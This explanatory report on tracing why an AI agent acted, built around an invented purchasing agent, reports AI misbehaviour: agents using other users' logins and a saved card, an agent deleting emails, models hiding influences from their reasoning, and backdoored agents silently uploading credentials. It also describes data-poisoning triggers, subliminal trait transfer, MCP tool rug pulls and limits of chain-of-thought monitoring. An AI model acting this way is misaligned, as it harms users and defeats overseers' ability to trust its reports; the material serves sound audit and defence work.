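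When the context nears the model's limit in the middle of a task, a harness may also replace part of the history with a summary, a step known as context compaction. The log can then contain an instruction that no longer reaches the model.

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a publicly reported incident in which an AI assistant with access to a mailbox deleted business emails after compaction had removed the instruction not to delete them. There was no objective way to tell what else compaction had removed. The account is one sentence long and names neither the people nor the product, so it is better used as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

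When the model in such a session chose to delete the emails, its input no longer contained the instruction. But a full transcript would show the instruction near the top and the deletions further down, so a reader would naturally conclude that the agent had disobeyed. A company that misread the log this way might replace the model when it needed to change the harness.

The purchasing agent could fail in the same way if the buyer began by telling it to get two quotes before placing any order. To tell whether the agent disobeyed that instruction or lost it during compaction, an auditor needs the context of the call that produced the order. A proxy's copy of the call provides that context. Without a copy, the harness has to log every compaction, with the text before and after.

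Hou and colleagues' LMLineage, a system that runs alongside an agent, displays compactions and memory saves as separate events on the session's timeline. It can also compact more selectively by comparing the meaning of each output sentence with passages in the input and condensing a document only when no output has matched it for two turns.

This method can miss the influence of prohibitions, because an agent that obeys "do not delete" may never write anything resembling those words. The instruction would look unused even though the agent was following it. LMLineage therefore never condenses the user's prompts or text from memory. It could still condense a purchasing policy that the agent had fetched with a tool, even if the policy contained the rule about two quotes.

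### Contamination between users

Many organisations let several people use one agent with a shared memory. A note the agent saves there can be right for the user who prompted it and wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. In the paper's example, one user tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. Another user later asks for last year's patient count, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number with no sign that the agent used someone else's definition.

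The experiments covered two kinds of shared state, both with GPT-4o. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records in two databases, eICU and MIMIC-III, and saved each question with its solution. The other agent helped users of a simulated Slack workspace and could see the full history of everyone's requests.

The researchers wrote 34 harmless conventions, such as rounding costs to whole numbers, and matched each with up to three later tasks where following the convention would be wrong. They ran every task with and without the earlier conversation in the shared state. Because the agent completed all the tasks correctly without that conversation, they could attribute a changed result to the other user's convention. They then repeated the test, using a language model to remove personal preferences and local rules from each interaction before storing it.

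| Shared state | Results changed, no cleaning | Results changed, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |
| eICU solutions | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III solutions | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked much better on conversations because it removed only text. In the hospital system, it could delete the sentence about rounding but leave the rounding function in the saved code, which the agent then copied. Conventions that shaped a whole solution, such as the order of its steps, were the hardest to remove.

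The researchers chose tasks that the convention could spoil, so failure rates should be lower in ordinary use. The type of failure is still a concern, because a user might well accept a wrong answer. On eICU without cleaning, 98 per cent of the failures were wrong answers and 2 per cent were missing answers. On MIMIC-III, 41 per cent were missing answers, which users would at least have noticed.

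The note about C could be a case of this. A colleague may have told the agent that C was trusted for small stationery orders, and the memory may have kept the judgement without the limit. Everyone involved would have acted honestly, so a search for an attacker would find nothing.

### Memory entries with the wrong owner

The agent can also mistake one user's details for another's. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this using login details, because the account an agent enters shows whose entry it used. They built a shared memory from 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users. For 84.7 per cent of the apps a task required, a search of this memory returned somebody else's login among its top five results.

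The agents rarely used these logins. An agent based on a DeepSeek model used another person's login in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the details as facts about the current user. An auditor who assumed that every retrieved entry influenced the agent would have been wrong nearly every time.

So and colleagues then tested a harder case. They replaced the user's login for one app with another person's, worded as if it were the user's own record. Seven agents each used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs (80 to 94 per cent). Depending on the model, 4 to 15 of those runs changed something in the other person's account. Checking whether the task succeeded did little to detect the problem, since 29 runs passed the benchmark's official check while using the wrong person's login. In one, the agent used the other person's saved card to buy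 the earbuds the user had asked for.

Naming the owner in each entry prevented nearly all of this misuse. In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the names were present, misuse occurred in 92 runs without the names and 1 run with them. When the researchers named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned. Information about an entry's origin can therefore change what the agent does as well as help a later investigator, and a mistake in it can mislead both. According to So and colleagues, the owner's name therefore has to come from an authenticated source.

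### Influence through shared files

Agents can also affect each other through places that nobody set up as memory. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes experiments in which four agents shared a scratch store for temporary results without being told that it was shared. Within 20 steps, agents were finding and using each other's results.

A search of the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's result, and whose tasks depended on one another, found only 21 that mentioned another worker, agent or process. An investigator who relied on this reasoning would usually have missed the other party, but a log of reads and writes would have shown the exchange.

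The experiments give no sign that the agents were deliberately sending messages, since they wrote to the store about as often when no other agent could read it. With one version of the instructions, GPT-6 Astra wrote to it in all 50 tests with a shared store and all 50 with a private one. An agent can influence another just by saving its own work where the other will look.

Engineers can create channels between agent runs without noticing. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines 14 cases of agents running in parallel, drawn from 15 public code repositories. In one case, information could pass between runs through ordinary execution tools, even without a shared folder. Some web-testing environments used shared accounts and application addresses, which were also possible channels. A retail benchmark, by contrast, created fresh data for each trial. Separate task numbers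 in a log are therefore weak evidence that two runs were independent.

In the supplier case, the team notes file is the obvious shared channel. Even if the company starts logging each time the agent opens it, an entry with only the filename won't show which version the agent read or which lines the other user's agent had added. A version-control system, which stores every revision with its author, would supply both if the agents save their changes through it under separate accounts. If the agents share an account, the history will show the edit but not whose agent made it.

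### The fields a memory entry needs

To trace the note about C, the company needs five pieces of information that the sentence doesn't contain. The last column of the table continues the invented example.

| Field | What to record | Possible entry for the note about C |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The software or agent that saved the text, and the user and task it was serving | The harness, after a stationery order for a colleague |
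| Source | The message, page or tool result behind each claim, and how it arrived | The colleague's message of 3 March |
| Time | When the entry was first written and each time it changed | Written 3 March, shortened 1 April |
| Transformations | Each summary, merge or edit, with the earlier text | "Trusted for small stationery orders" became "trusted" |
| Readers | Each model call whose context contained the entry or a text derived from it | The order to C and two earlier orders |

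The software has to fill in these fields from its own records, because outside text can imitate them if the model writes them as part of the note. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, note that a model receives trusted and untrusted text in one stream, and that an attacker can copy even the markers that identify the speaker, since they are also text. Xu and colleagues therefore store an entry's source, trust level and history of transformations separately from its content. In their design, a claim inherits the trust level of its least trusted source, and rewording the claim can't raise that level.

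If labels are based on the channel, a prompt that C's website filled in would probably still count as the buyer's words, so the source field should also record whether a link supplied the prompt.

A provenance log may need to list several sources for one memory entry. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes conversations in which ordinary requests gradually changed an agent's long-term memory file. In one example, the messages included a reminder that the user didn't want extra checks to interrupt similar actions. No single message caused the harm, so a source field that holds only one message would point to whichever came last.

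The transformations field must also cover texts derived from the entry. NeuroTaint's label partly does this, since it stayed with a financial forecast from one session to another. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned new skills from old ones, some of which were harmful. Deleting the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while deleting everything derived from them recovered more, though not all of it.

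The list of a note's readers is the field most likely to be missing. Xu and colleagues' memory record has no field for it, and keeping the list can require many entries because one popular note may enter thousands of contexts. Without it, a company that finds a bad note can't tell which decisions to review. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem for deletion, which has to reach every derived copy held by every agent that read the original. If the purchasing company has the list, it can find the two earlier orders made with the note about C in the context and rerun all three orders without the note.

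## Accounting for the model, its tool descriptions and its servers

Even if the company traced every web page and memory entry, it would still have to account for the new model version and the new tool description introduced in the week before the order. A model's weights and the numerical conditions it runs under help determine its output, but most logs contain very little about either.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

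Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that the new model can acquire a preference from such text even if the text never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same original model, on what remained. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) When asked about its favorite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers with broadly harmful behavior also passed it on through numbers.

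Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. A teacher model set to prefer dolphins paraphrased sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student trained on the remaining paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student whose teacher had no set preference. When every sentence criticised dolphins, the gain was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals in the study, and for owls it wasn't statistically significant.

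In principle, then, the purchasing agent's new model could favor supplier C because an earlier model that favored C wrote some of the new model's training data. A search of that data for C's name might find nothing.

### Why a content check misses the trait

A content check looks for text that mentions or hints at the trait. Number sequences contain no such text, because the signal is in which numbers the teacher model chose from the many acceptable ones.

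*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works in two open models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal numerical values in one direction. The shift makes the model favor cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which digits it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those digits develops nearly the same shift and starts to favor cats too. Undoing the shift in trained students removed more than half of the new preference. The side effect on digits differs between models, which would explain why the transfer usually works only when the teacher and student have the same starting weights.

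Each example can look harmless even when the whole set carries a lot of information. As an invented illustration, suppose the natural logarithm of an answer's probability is on average 0.001 higher under the cat-loving teacher than under the ordinary model. Over 10,000 answers the differences add up to 10, so the set is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times more probable under the teacher. Someone with both models could calculate this, but an auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for has no such teacher to compare.

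Researchers are working on ways around that problem. *SALVE*, a method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), works backwards from the data to a prompt that expresses the hidden trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) averages what a model learns from several datasets, so that the parts specific to each task tend to cancel and the shared trait remains. Rewriting the data is less promising, since paraphrasing worked examples of reasoning did not reliably stop the transfer in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026).

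### When the transfer fails, and when it spreads further

The effect is fragile. Most of the open-model experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the original weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent. A developer who trains all the weights may therefore face less risk than a company that adapts a model with LoRA.

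Under favorable conditions, though, a teacher model can pass on more than a preference for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none of the others. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its most likely tokens, which carry more information than the finished text. A different base model did no better than a control when the researchers tried to pass it a letter-counting skill.

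A preference can pass between model families through ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 write short answers to everyday requests while instructed to favor a target such as Ronald Reagan. They removed every visible reference to the target. A Llama model trained on the answers named Reagan as a favorite in 74 per cent of tests and a Qwen model in 96 per cent, while models trained on clean answers never did. None of 11 checks on the data reliably stopped the effect, including one by a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. The mechanism is probably different from the one behind the number sequences. Gisler and colleagues point out that associations with the target survived the filters in an earlier version of this work, and any model could learn from those. The main datasets also contained only poisoned answers, and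 the attack weakened as the share of clean ones rose.

An attacker may be able to influence a model without writing any of its training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that carefully selecting existing examples, each pairing a better answer with a worse one, passed a hidden trait to different models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through the scores one model gives another during training, although this happened under only some of the 48 sets of conditions in the study. A record of who wrote the training data would miss both routes.

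### Backdoors from poisoned documents

Subliminal learning can happen by accident. In data poisoning, someone plants training documents on purpose, often to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text included planted documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred of these documents weren't enough, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

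Getting a model to produce gibberish is a very simple goal for an attack, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the behaviors as low-stakes. Further training on clean data also weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. It was therefore unclear whether the effects of poisoning could last through the later training that turns a model into an agent, or make that agent do something specific.

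In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that it can do both. They planted documents stating that a certain trigger called for a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They then trained the models into command-line agents using only clean data. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command.

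| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Planting this command took about half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1 per cent of the training text, far more than the gibberish took. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model output the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests. Nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant an action like this one. But Hu and colleagues didn't test the more effective file-path trigger with fewer poisoned documents, and success rose with model size throughout.

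The file-path trigger is hard for an auditor to detect because it can come from the user's own request. A full log would contain both the path and the command, but only a rule in the model's weights would connect them. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the rule either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3 per cent.

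Attackers can also poison a model after the first stage of training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool description is easier to inspect than training data, provided someone keeps it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the harness requests a list of a server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and parameters, and this text normally goes into the model's context before the model acts. Zuplo, a software vendor, cites a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that a server can use this text to manipulate a model even if the model never calls one of the server's tools.

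OpenTelemetry records the full list of tool definitions only if someone opts in, so a default log wouldn't show that the description of a tool the agent never called had recommended C. MCP doesn't supply that record either, since it has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, according to Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*.

A server can also change a tool's description after a user has approved the tool, which security researchers call a rug pull. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated one with a tool that offered a random fact of the day. Once the user had approved it, the server replaced its description with one instructing the model to redirect messages the user sent through a different tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, notes that MCP has no integrity check for tool definitions and that clients don't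 alert users when one changes. Other settings can also change after approval. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?* describes how researchers at Check Point got Cursor, a coding assistant, to keep treating a configuration entry as approved after the command behind it had changed.

Changes are common, and most are probably routine maintenance. By the latest releases, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the tools tracked in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) and dropped another 22.1 per cent. An auditor can't count on finding the old text later. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 version changes across 8,900 servers in an MCP registry that kept no versions of the tool definitions.

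A saved tool description doesn't establish what the tool did. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that a request that gave only a name for a new code repository created a public repository in version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server and a private one in version 1.4. The tool's description also changed between those versions, but the study found that even releases with matching descriptions can handle the same call differently.

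A tool's behaviour can also change while its server's version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical test calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22, seven tools behaved differently from the first day, but every server's recorded version was unchanged. In a test of rug pulls, screening tools with such calls before an agent relied on them cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent. For the price lookup, the purchasing company could save the answer to a fixed query each day, as well as the tool's description.

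### One name for successive models

Providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. A log that recorded only the name "GPT-4o" would have shown neither the update nor the withdrawal.

Many providers also offer dated versions that they promise not to replace. The purchasing company should request one of these and log both the model name it requested and the name returned with each response. It would still be relying on the provider's word, because the provider could compress the weights to save memory, or add a filter in front of the model, without changing the date in the name.

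A customer can look for changes to a model or its servers by sending the same few hundred requests every day. If the answers shift abruptly, something has changed, although the customer can't tell whether it was the weights, a filter or the server software. The comparison has to allow for some variation, because an unchanged model can answer the same request in different ways.

### How other customers' requests can change an answer

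Some of that variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Even at zero, the same input can give different outputs on most servers.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the problem to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and a change in the batch's size can change the arithmetic for every request in it. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the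 answer then continues from a different word.

In a passage quoted in *11th September 2025* (Willison, 2025), the lab identifies the server's load as the main cause, because it varies from moment to moment and changes the batch size. A common earlier explanation was parallel processing, in which parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab replies that a typical model call usually contains no operation where that order would matter.

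The lab ran one request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). It then replaced the software for the main calculations with versions that do the arithmetic the same way at any batch size, and all 1,000 outputs matched. The lab has released the code. Morph puts the overhead of fully repeatable output at about 34 per cent, which a provider has little reason to accept unless customers ask for repeatable output. The fix only deals with batch size, so a different chip or software release can still change the result.

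By the counterfactual definition, other customers' traffic can influence the order to C. None of their text reaches the purchasing agent, but the number of requests they send can change the outcome of a close choice. The rounding would not change a strong preference for C at the final step, but it might change an early word in the agent's reasoning, which could lead the agent to look up different prices.

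### What to record, and what a hash leaves unknown

How much of this a company can record depends mainly on whether it runs the model itself.

| Influence | What to record | What a customer can usually get from a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Training | For each dataset, its source and hash, and the models that wrote, selected or scored its contents | A general description, unless the contract requires more |
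| Model version | A hash of the weights, including any add-on such as LoRA | A model name, preferably dated |
| Tool descriptions | The full definition of every tool in the context, its hash, and the server's address and version | Everything the customer's own harness passed to the model |
| Server conditions | Temperature and other settings, software version, chip type and batch size | The settings the customer chose, but rarely the rest |

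The training row is most useful when inspecting the data itself reveals little. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it, since a preference for dolphins is much easier to detect in the teacher model than in the paraphrases it writes. But the developer writes the lineage record and could leave a dataset out of it.

A hash of the weights shows only whether two files are identical. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to behave normally until the date in the system prompt reached 2026. After that, the agents carried out at least 99.6 per cent of requests with an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials, and their replies never mentioned it. A company that downloaded such a model could check its hash against the publisher's and find a match, because the publisher had built the backdoor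 into the weights before hashing them.

Testing the model without knowing the trigger is unlikely to help. If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary requests, a test of 300 requests has about a 3 per cent chance of including it (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). General benchmarks didn't separate the poisoned agents from harmless ones either.

A company that has the model's weights can test for a backdoor as well as compare hashes. Pallakonda and colleagues detected the backdoor by running the model at high temperature, which sometimes set off the upload without the trigger, and by comparing the weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. Customers of a hosted model can do neither, but they can check each tool call before it runs. A monitor that did this caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate calls. However, all the uploads used the same command, so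 the test doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise a different one. An order to supplier C would be even harder to catch, because the purchasing agent is supposed to place orders.

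## Testing what influenced an action: the agent's explanation and controlled reruns

By now the purchasing company has a list of things that might have led its agent to supplier C: ten web pages, a memory note, an edited notes file, a new tool description and a new model. To find out which mattered, the company can ask the agent or run it again with something changed.

### Asking the agent for its reasons

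Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text doesn't always include the inputs that affected the answer, so the company can't determine what influenced the agent just by reading it.

To test whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed the bias but did not mention it in their explanations.

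In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often two reasoning models acknowledged, in their explanations, a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more reliable.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions and found higher rates of acknowledgement. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 cases where the hint had changed the answer, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Some of the difference between the studies comes from the method, because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying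 the same reasoning in a second way also raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent. An investigator therefore can't take a rate from one of these studies and apply it to another agent.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but only 35.5 per cent when the hint was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Of the hints Young tried, this claim is the closest to the note about C.

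All these hints were part of the question, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared hints in the user's message with hints in a tool's result, using 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The researchers asked about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and planted identically worded evidence of the user's views in one place or the other. They then counted how often an answer followed those views without the model stating in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor the answer. All 15 models did this more often when the evidence came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

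Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. The gap between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because unacknowledged tailoring also became more common with user messages.

This measure is stricter than Young's, since it counts a model as silent if the model mentions the user's views without stating a decision to follow them. Opinions about refugees are also very different from purchasing decisions. But all ten of the purchasing agent's web pages arrived as tool results, and these models' reasoning was least informative for material that arrived that way.

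### When the reasoning still helps

The agent's reasoning is worth keeping because the investigator can test any influence it mentions. If the agent wrote that its notes list C as trusted, the company would start with the memory note. If the agent didn't mention the note, that would be much weaker evidence that the note had no effect.

An investigator should ask for the reasoning as well as the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for keywords related to a hint in 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted answer. Keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The search may overstate how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", and long reasoning offers more chances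 for an accidental match.

Reasoning can also look relevant but have little effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important a model's reasoning steps appear with how much they affect its answer. In 58 of 100 examples, a planted cue switched the model's answer. The model wrote about as many steps with the cue as without it, but substantially fewer of them affected the answer. A reader who judged the order to C by the quality of the argument for it could be relying on steps that had no effect on the decision.

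Some diagnostic tools rely on the agent's account anyway. *TRACE* (2026) has a model work backwards from a faulty answer through the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and treats phrases such as "According to the KB" (the knowledge base) as the key clue. It doesn't separately inspect the raw context files, so it could miss a memory note that the harness inserted and the agent never mentioned.

Written reasoning may also become less useful over time. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' limited control over this text as reassuring for people who monitor it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they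 write. These abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would do, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

### How a controlled rerun works

A rerun supplies the comparison that a log of one run lacks. For the memory note, the company would take these steps:

1. Choose the outcome to measure. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action can contain several decisions with different causes. The note might explain why the agent chose C, while the price list explains the quantity. Here the outcome is whether the order names C.
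2. Restore the agent to its state before the decision, including its context, memory, files, model version and settings. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses a debugging tool to restore an agent in this way and freezes its context and memory before generating the next step again.
3. Run the agent many times without changing anything, to find out how often it chooses C.
4. Remove the note, or replace it with something neutral, and run the agent the same number of times.
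5. Compare the two rates.

If the agent chooses C in 50 per cent of runs with the note and 30 per cent of runs without it, the note raised the chance of choosing C by 20 percentage points.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool for such tests. The tool can edit the context, replace a tool's result, force a different action or swap the model from a given step onwards. Swapping the model would let the company test last week's new version, if the old one is still available.

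The tool can also regenerate a step without changing any inputs, to help locate the decision. Suppose the agent settles on C in its reasoning at step 6 and sends the order at step 7. If the company restarts the agent at step 7, it orders from C every time. If the company restarts it at step 6, the agent sometimes chooses another supplier. Restarting at step 2 also changes the outcome, but only because the agent then repeats step 6. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a restart still changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. The inputs worth testing are those in the context at that step.

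Having another model read the log takes much less compute but is not very accurate. Shah reports that on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs, the best such method identified the responsible step in only about 14 per cent of cases. Stronger models may have improved on this since, but they would still be judging from a single run.

### How many runs a test needs

An agent that chooses C half the time won't do so in exactly half of any small batch of runs. With ten runs in each condition, a 20-point difference could easily be chance. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition, or arm, is

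n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, the formula gives 93 runs per arm, or 186 in total. The number grows quickly as the effect gets smaller.

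| C chosen with the note | C chosen without it | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20 |
| 50% | 30% | 93 |
| 50% | 40% | 388 |

Leave-one-out testing of the ten web pages removes each page in turn. The ten removals can share a baseline, so the test needs eleven arms of 93 runs each, or 1,023 runs in total. At an assumed 20 cents a run, the test costs about $205, which is reasonable for a disputed contract but not for every order of printer paper.

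The company also has to correct for running ten tests. If none of the pages mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Because the tests share a baseline, the actual chance is somewhat lower, but still well above 5 per cent. A simple correction is to run each test at the 0.5 per cent significance level, which raises the requirement to about 159 runs per arm, or 1,749 in total.

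Even a clear result doesn't establish why the agent made a particular purchase. In 100 runs with the note, the agent would order from C about 50 times, and in 100 runs without it, 30 times. At least 20 of the 50 orders therefore depended on the note, but nobody can tell whether the real order was one of them. The company can say that the note made an order from C more likely. It could say that the agent chose C because of the note only if the rate without the note were much lower.

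### Testing several inputs at once

Leave-one-out is wasteful because each removal provides information about only one page. *ContextCite* (2024) popularised a more efficient method, which removes random sets of inputs and fits a simple model to the results. For the ten pages, the company could include each one in a run with a probability of one half, record whether the agent chose C, and fit

P(C) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₀v₁₀

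Here vᵢ is 1 if page i was in the context and 0 if it wasn't, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that page raises the chance of C. Every run now helps estimate all ten weights. If the pages' effects simply add up, roughly 186 runs can replace 1,023.

The fitted model is sparse, meaning it sets most weights to zero on the assumption that only a few inputs matter. If the assumption holds, even fewer runs are needed. However, each weight describes a page's average effect when about half the other pages are missing, whereas the real agent had all ten pages.

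A company with the model's weights can also use *ContextCite* without counting outcomes, by computing the probability the model assigns to a given text. This takes one pass through the model, whereas estimating the probability from outcomes takes dozens of runs. In one of the paper's experiments, a source counted as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two.

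Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, adapted this idea to agents. They rebuild the agent's history one item at a time and measure how much each new item raises the probability of the action it eventually took:

gainᵢ = log P(action | items 1 to i) − log P(action | items 1 to i − 1)

The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring items. A sentence scores well if removing it makes the action less likely and the sentence alone makes the action likely.

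In one test, a family's financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal but recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring item was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. That explanation is plausible, and no error message would have pointed to it. But the researchers evaluated only eight runs, all of which they designed themselves.

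A trained predictor of these effects can also replace most of the reruns. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits one from a model's attention values, internal numbers that govern how much each part of the text draws on earlier parts. The predictor can then score new cases with little compute. *TRACER* (2026) checked a different predictor against real reruns. Its system decides how much of each tool's output to keep in an agent's context and predicts the harm from those choices. The researchers restored saved states and ran the agent with and without one tool's full output. The predictor got the direction of the effect right in 84 per cent of cases. That is accurate enough to choose which inputs to test, but an auditor shouldn't report an influence when there is a one-in-six chance that the effect went in the opposite direction.

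### Two pages that make the same false claim

Suppose two of the ten pages falsely state that supplier A has stopped taking orders. The agent chooses C in 70 per cent of runs when it reads at least one of these pages, but in 20 per cent when it reads neither. Removing either page alone changes nothing, as with two memory notes that both call C trusted. A leave-one-out test would therefore show no influence from either page, although together they raised the chance of choosing C by 50 percentage points.

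Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result among its contributors, work better in this case. The method adds the inputs one at a time, credits each with the change it makes when added, and averages that credit over every possible order. The other eight pages have no effect here, so only the order of these two matters.

| Order of arrival | Credit to the first page | Credit to the second page |
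|---|---|---|
| First page, then second | 50 points | 0 |
| Second page, then first | 0 | 50 points |
| Average | 25 points | 25 points |

Equal credit fairly describes the pages' roles, but it doesn't predict the effect of blocking one of them, which would leave C's rate at 70 per cent. Each page's credit also shrinks as more pages repeat the claim. If all ten pages made the false claim, each would receive 5 points, and an auditor who ignored anything below 10 would miss them all.

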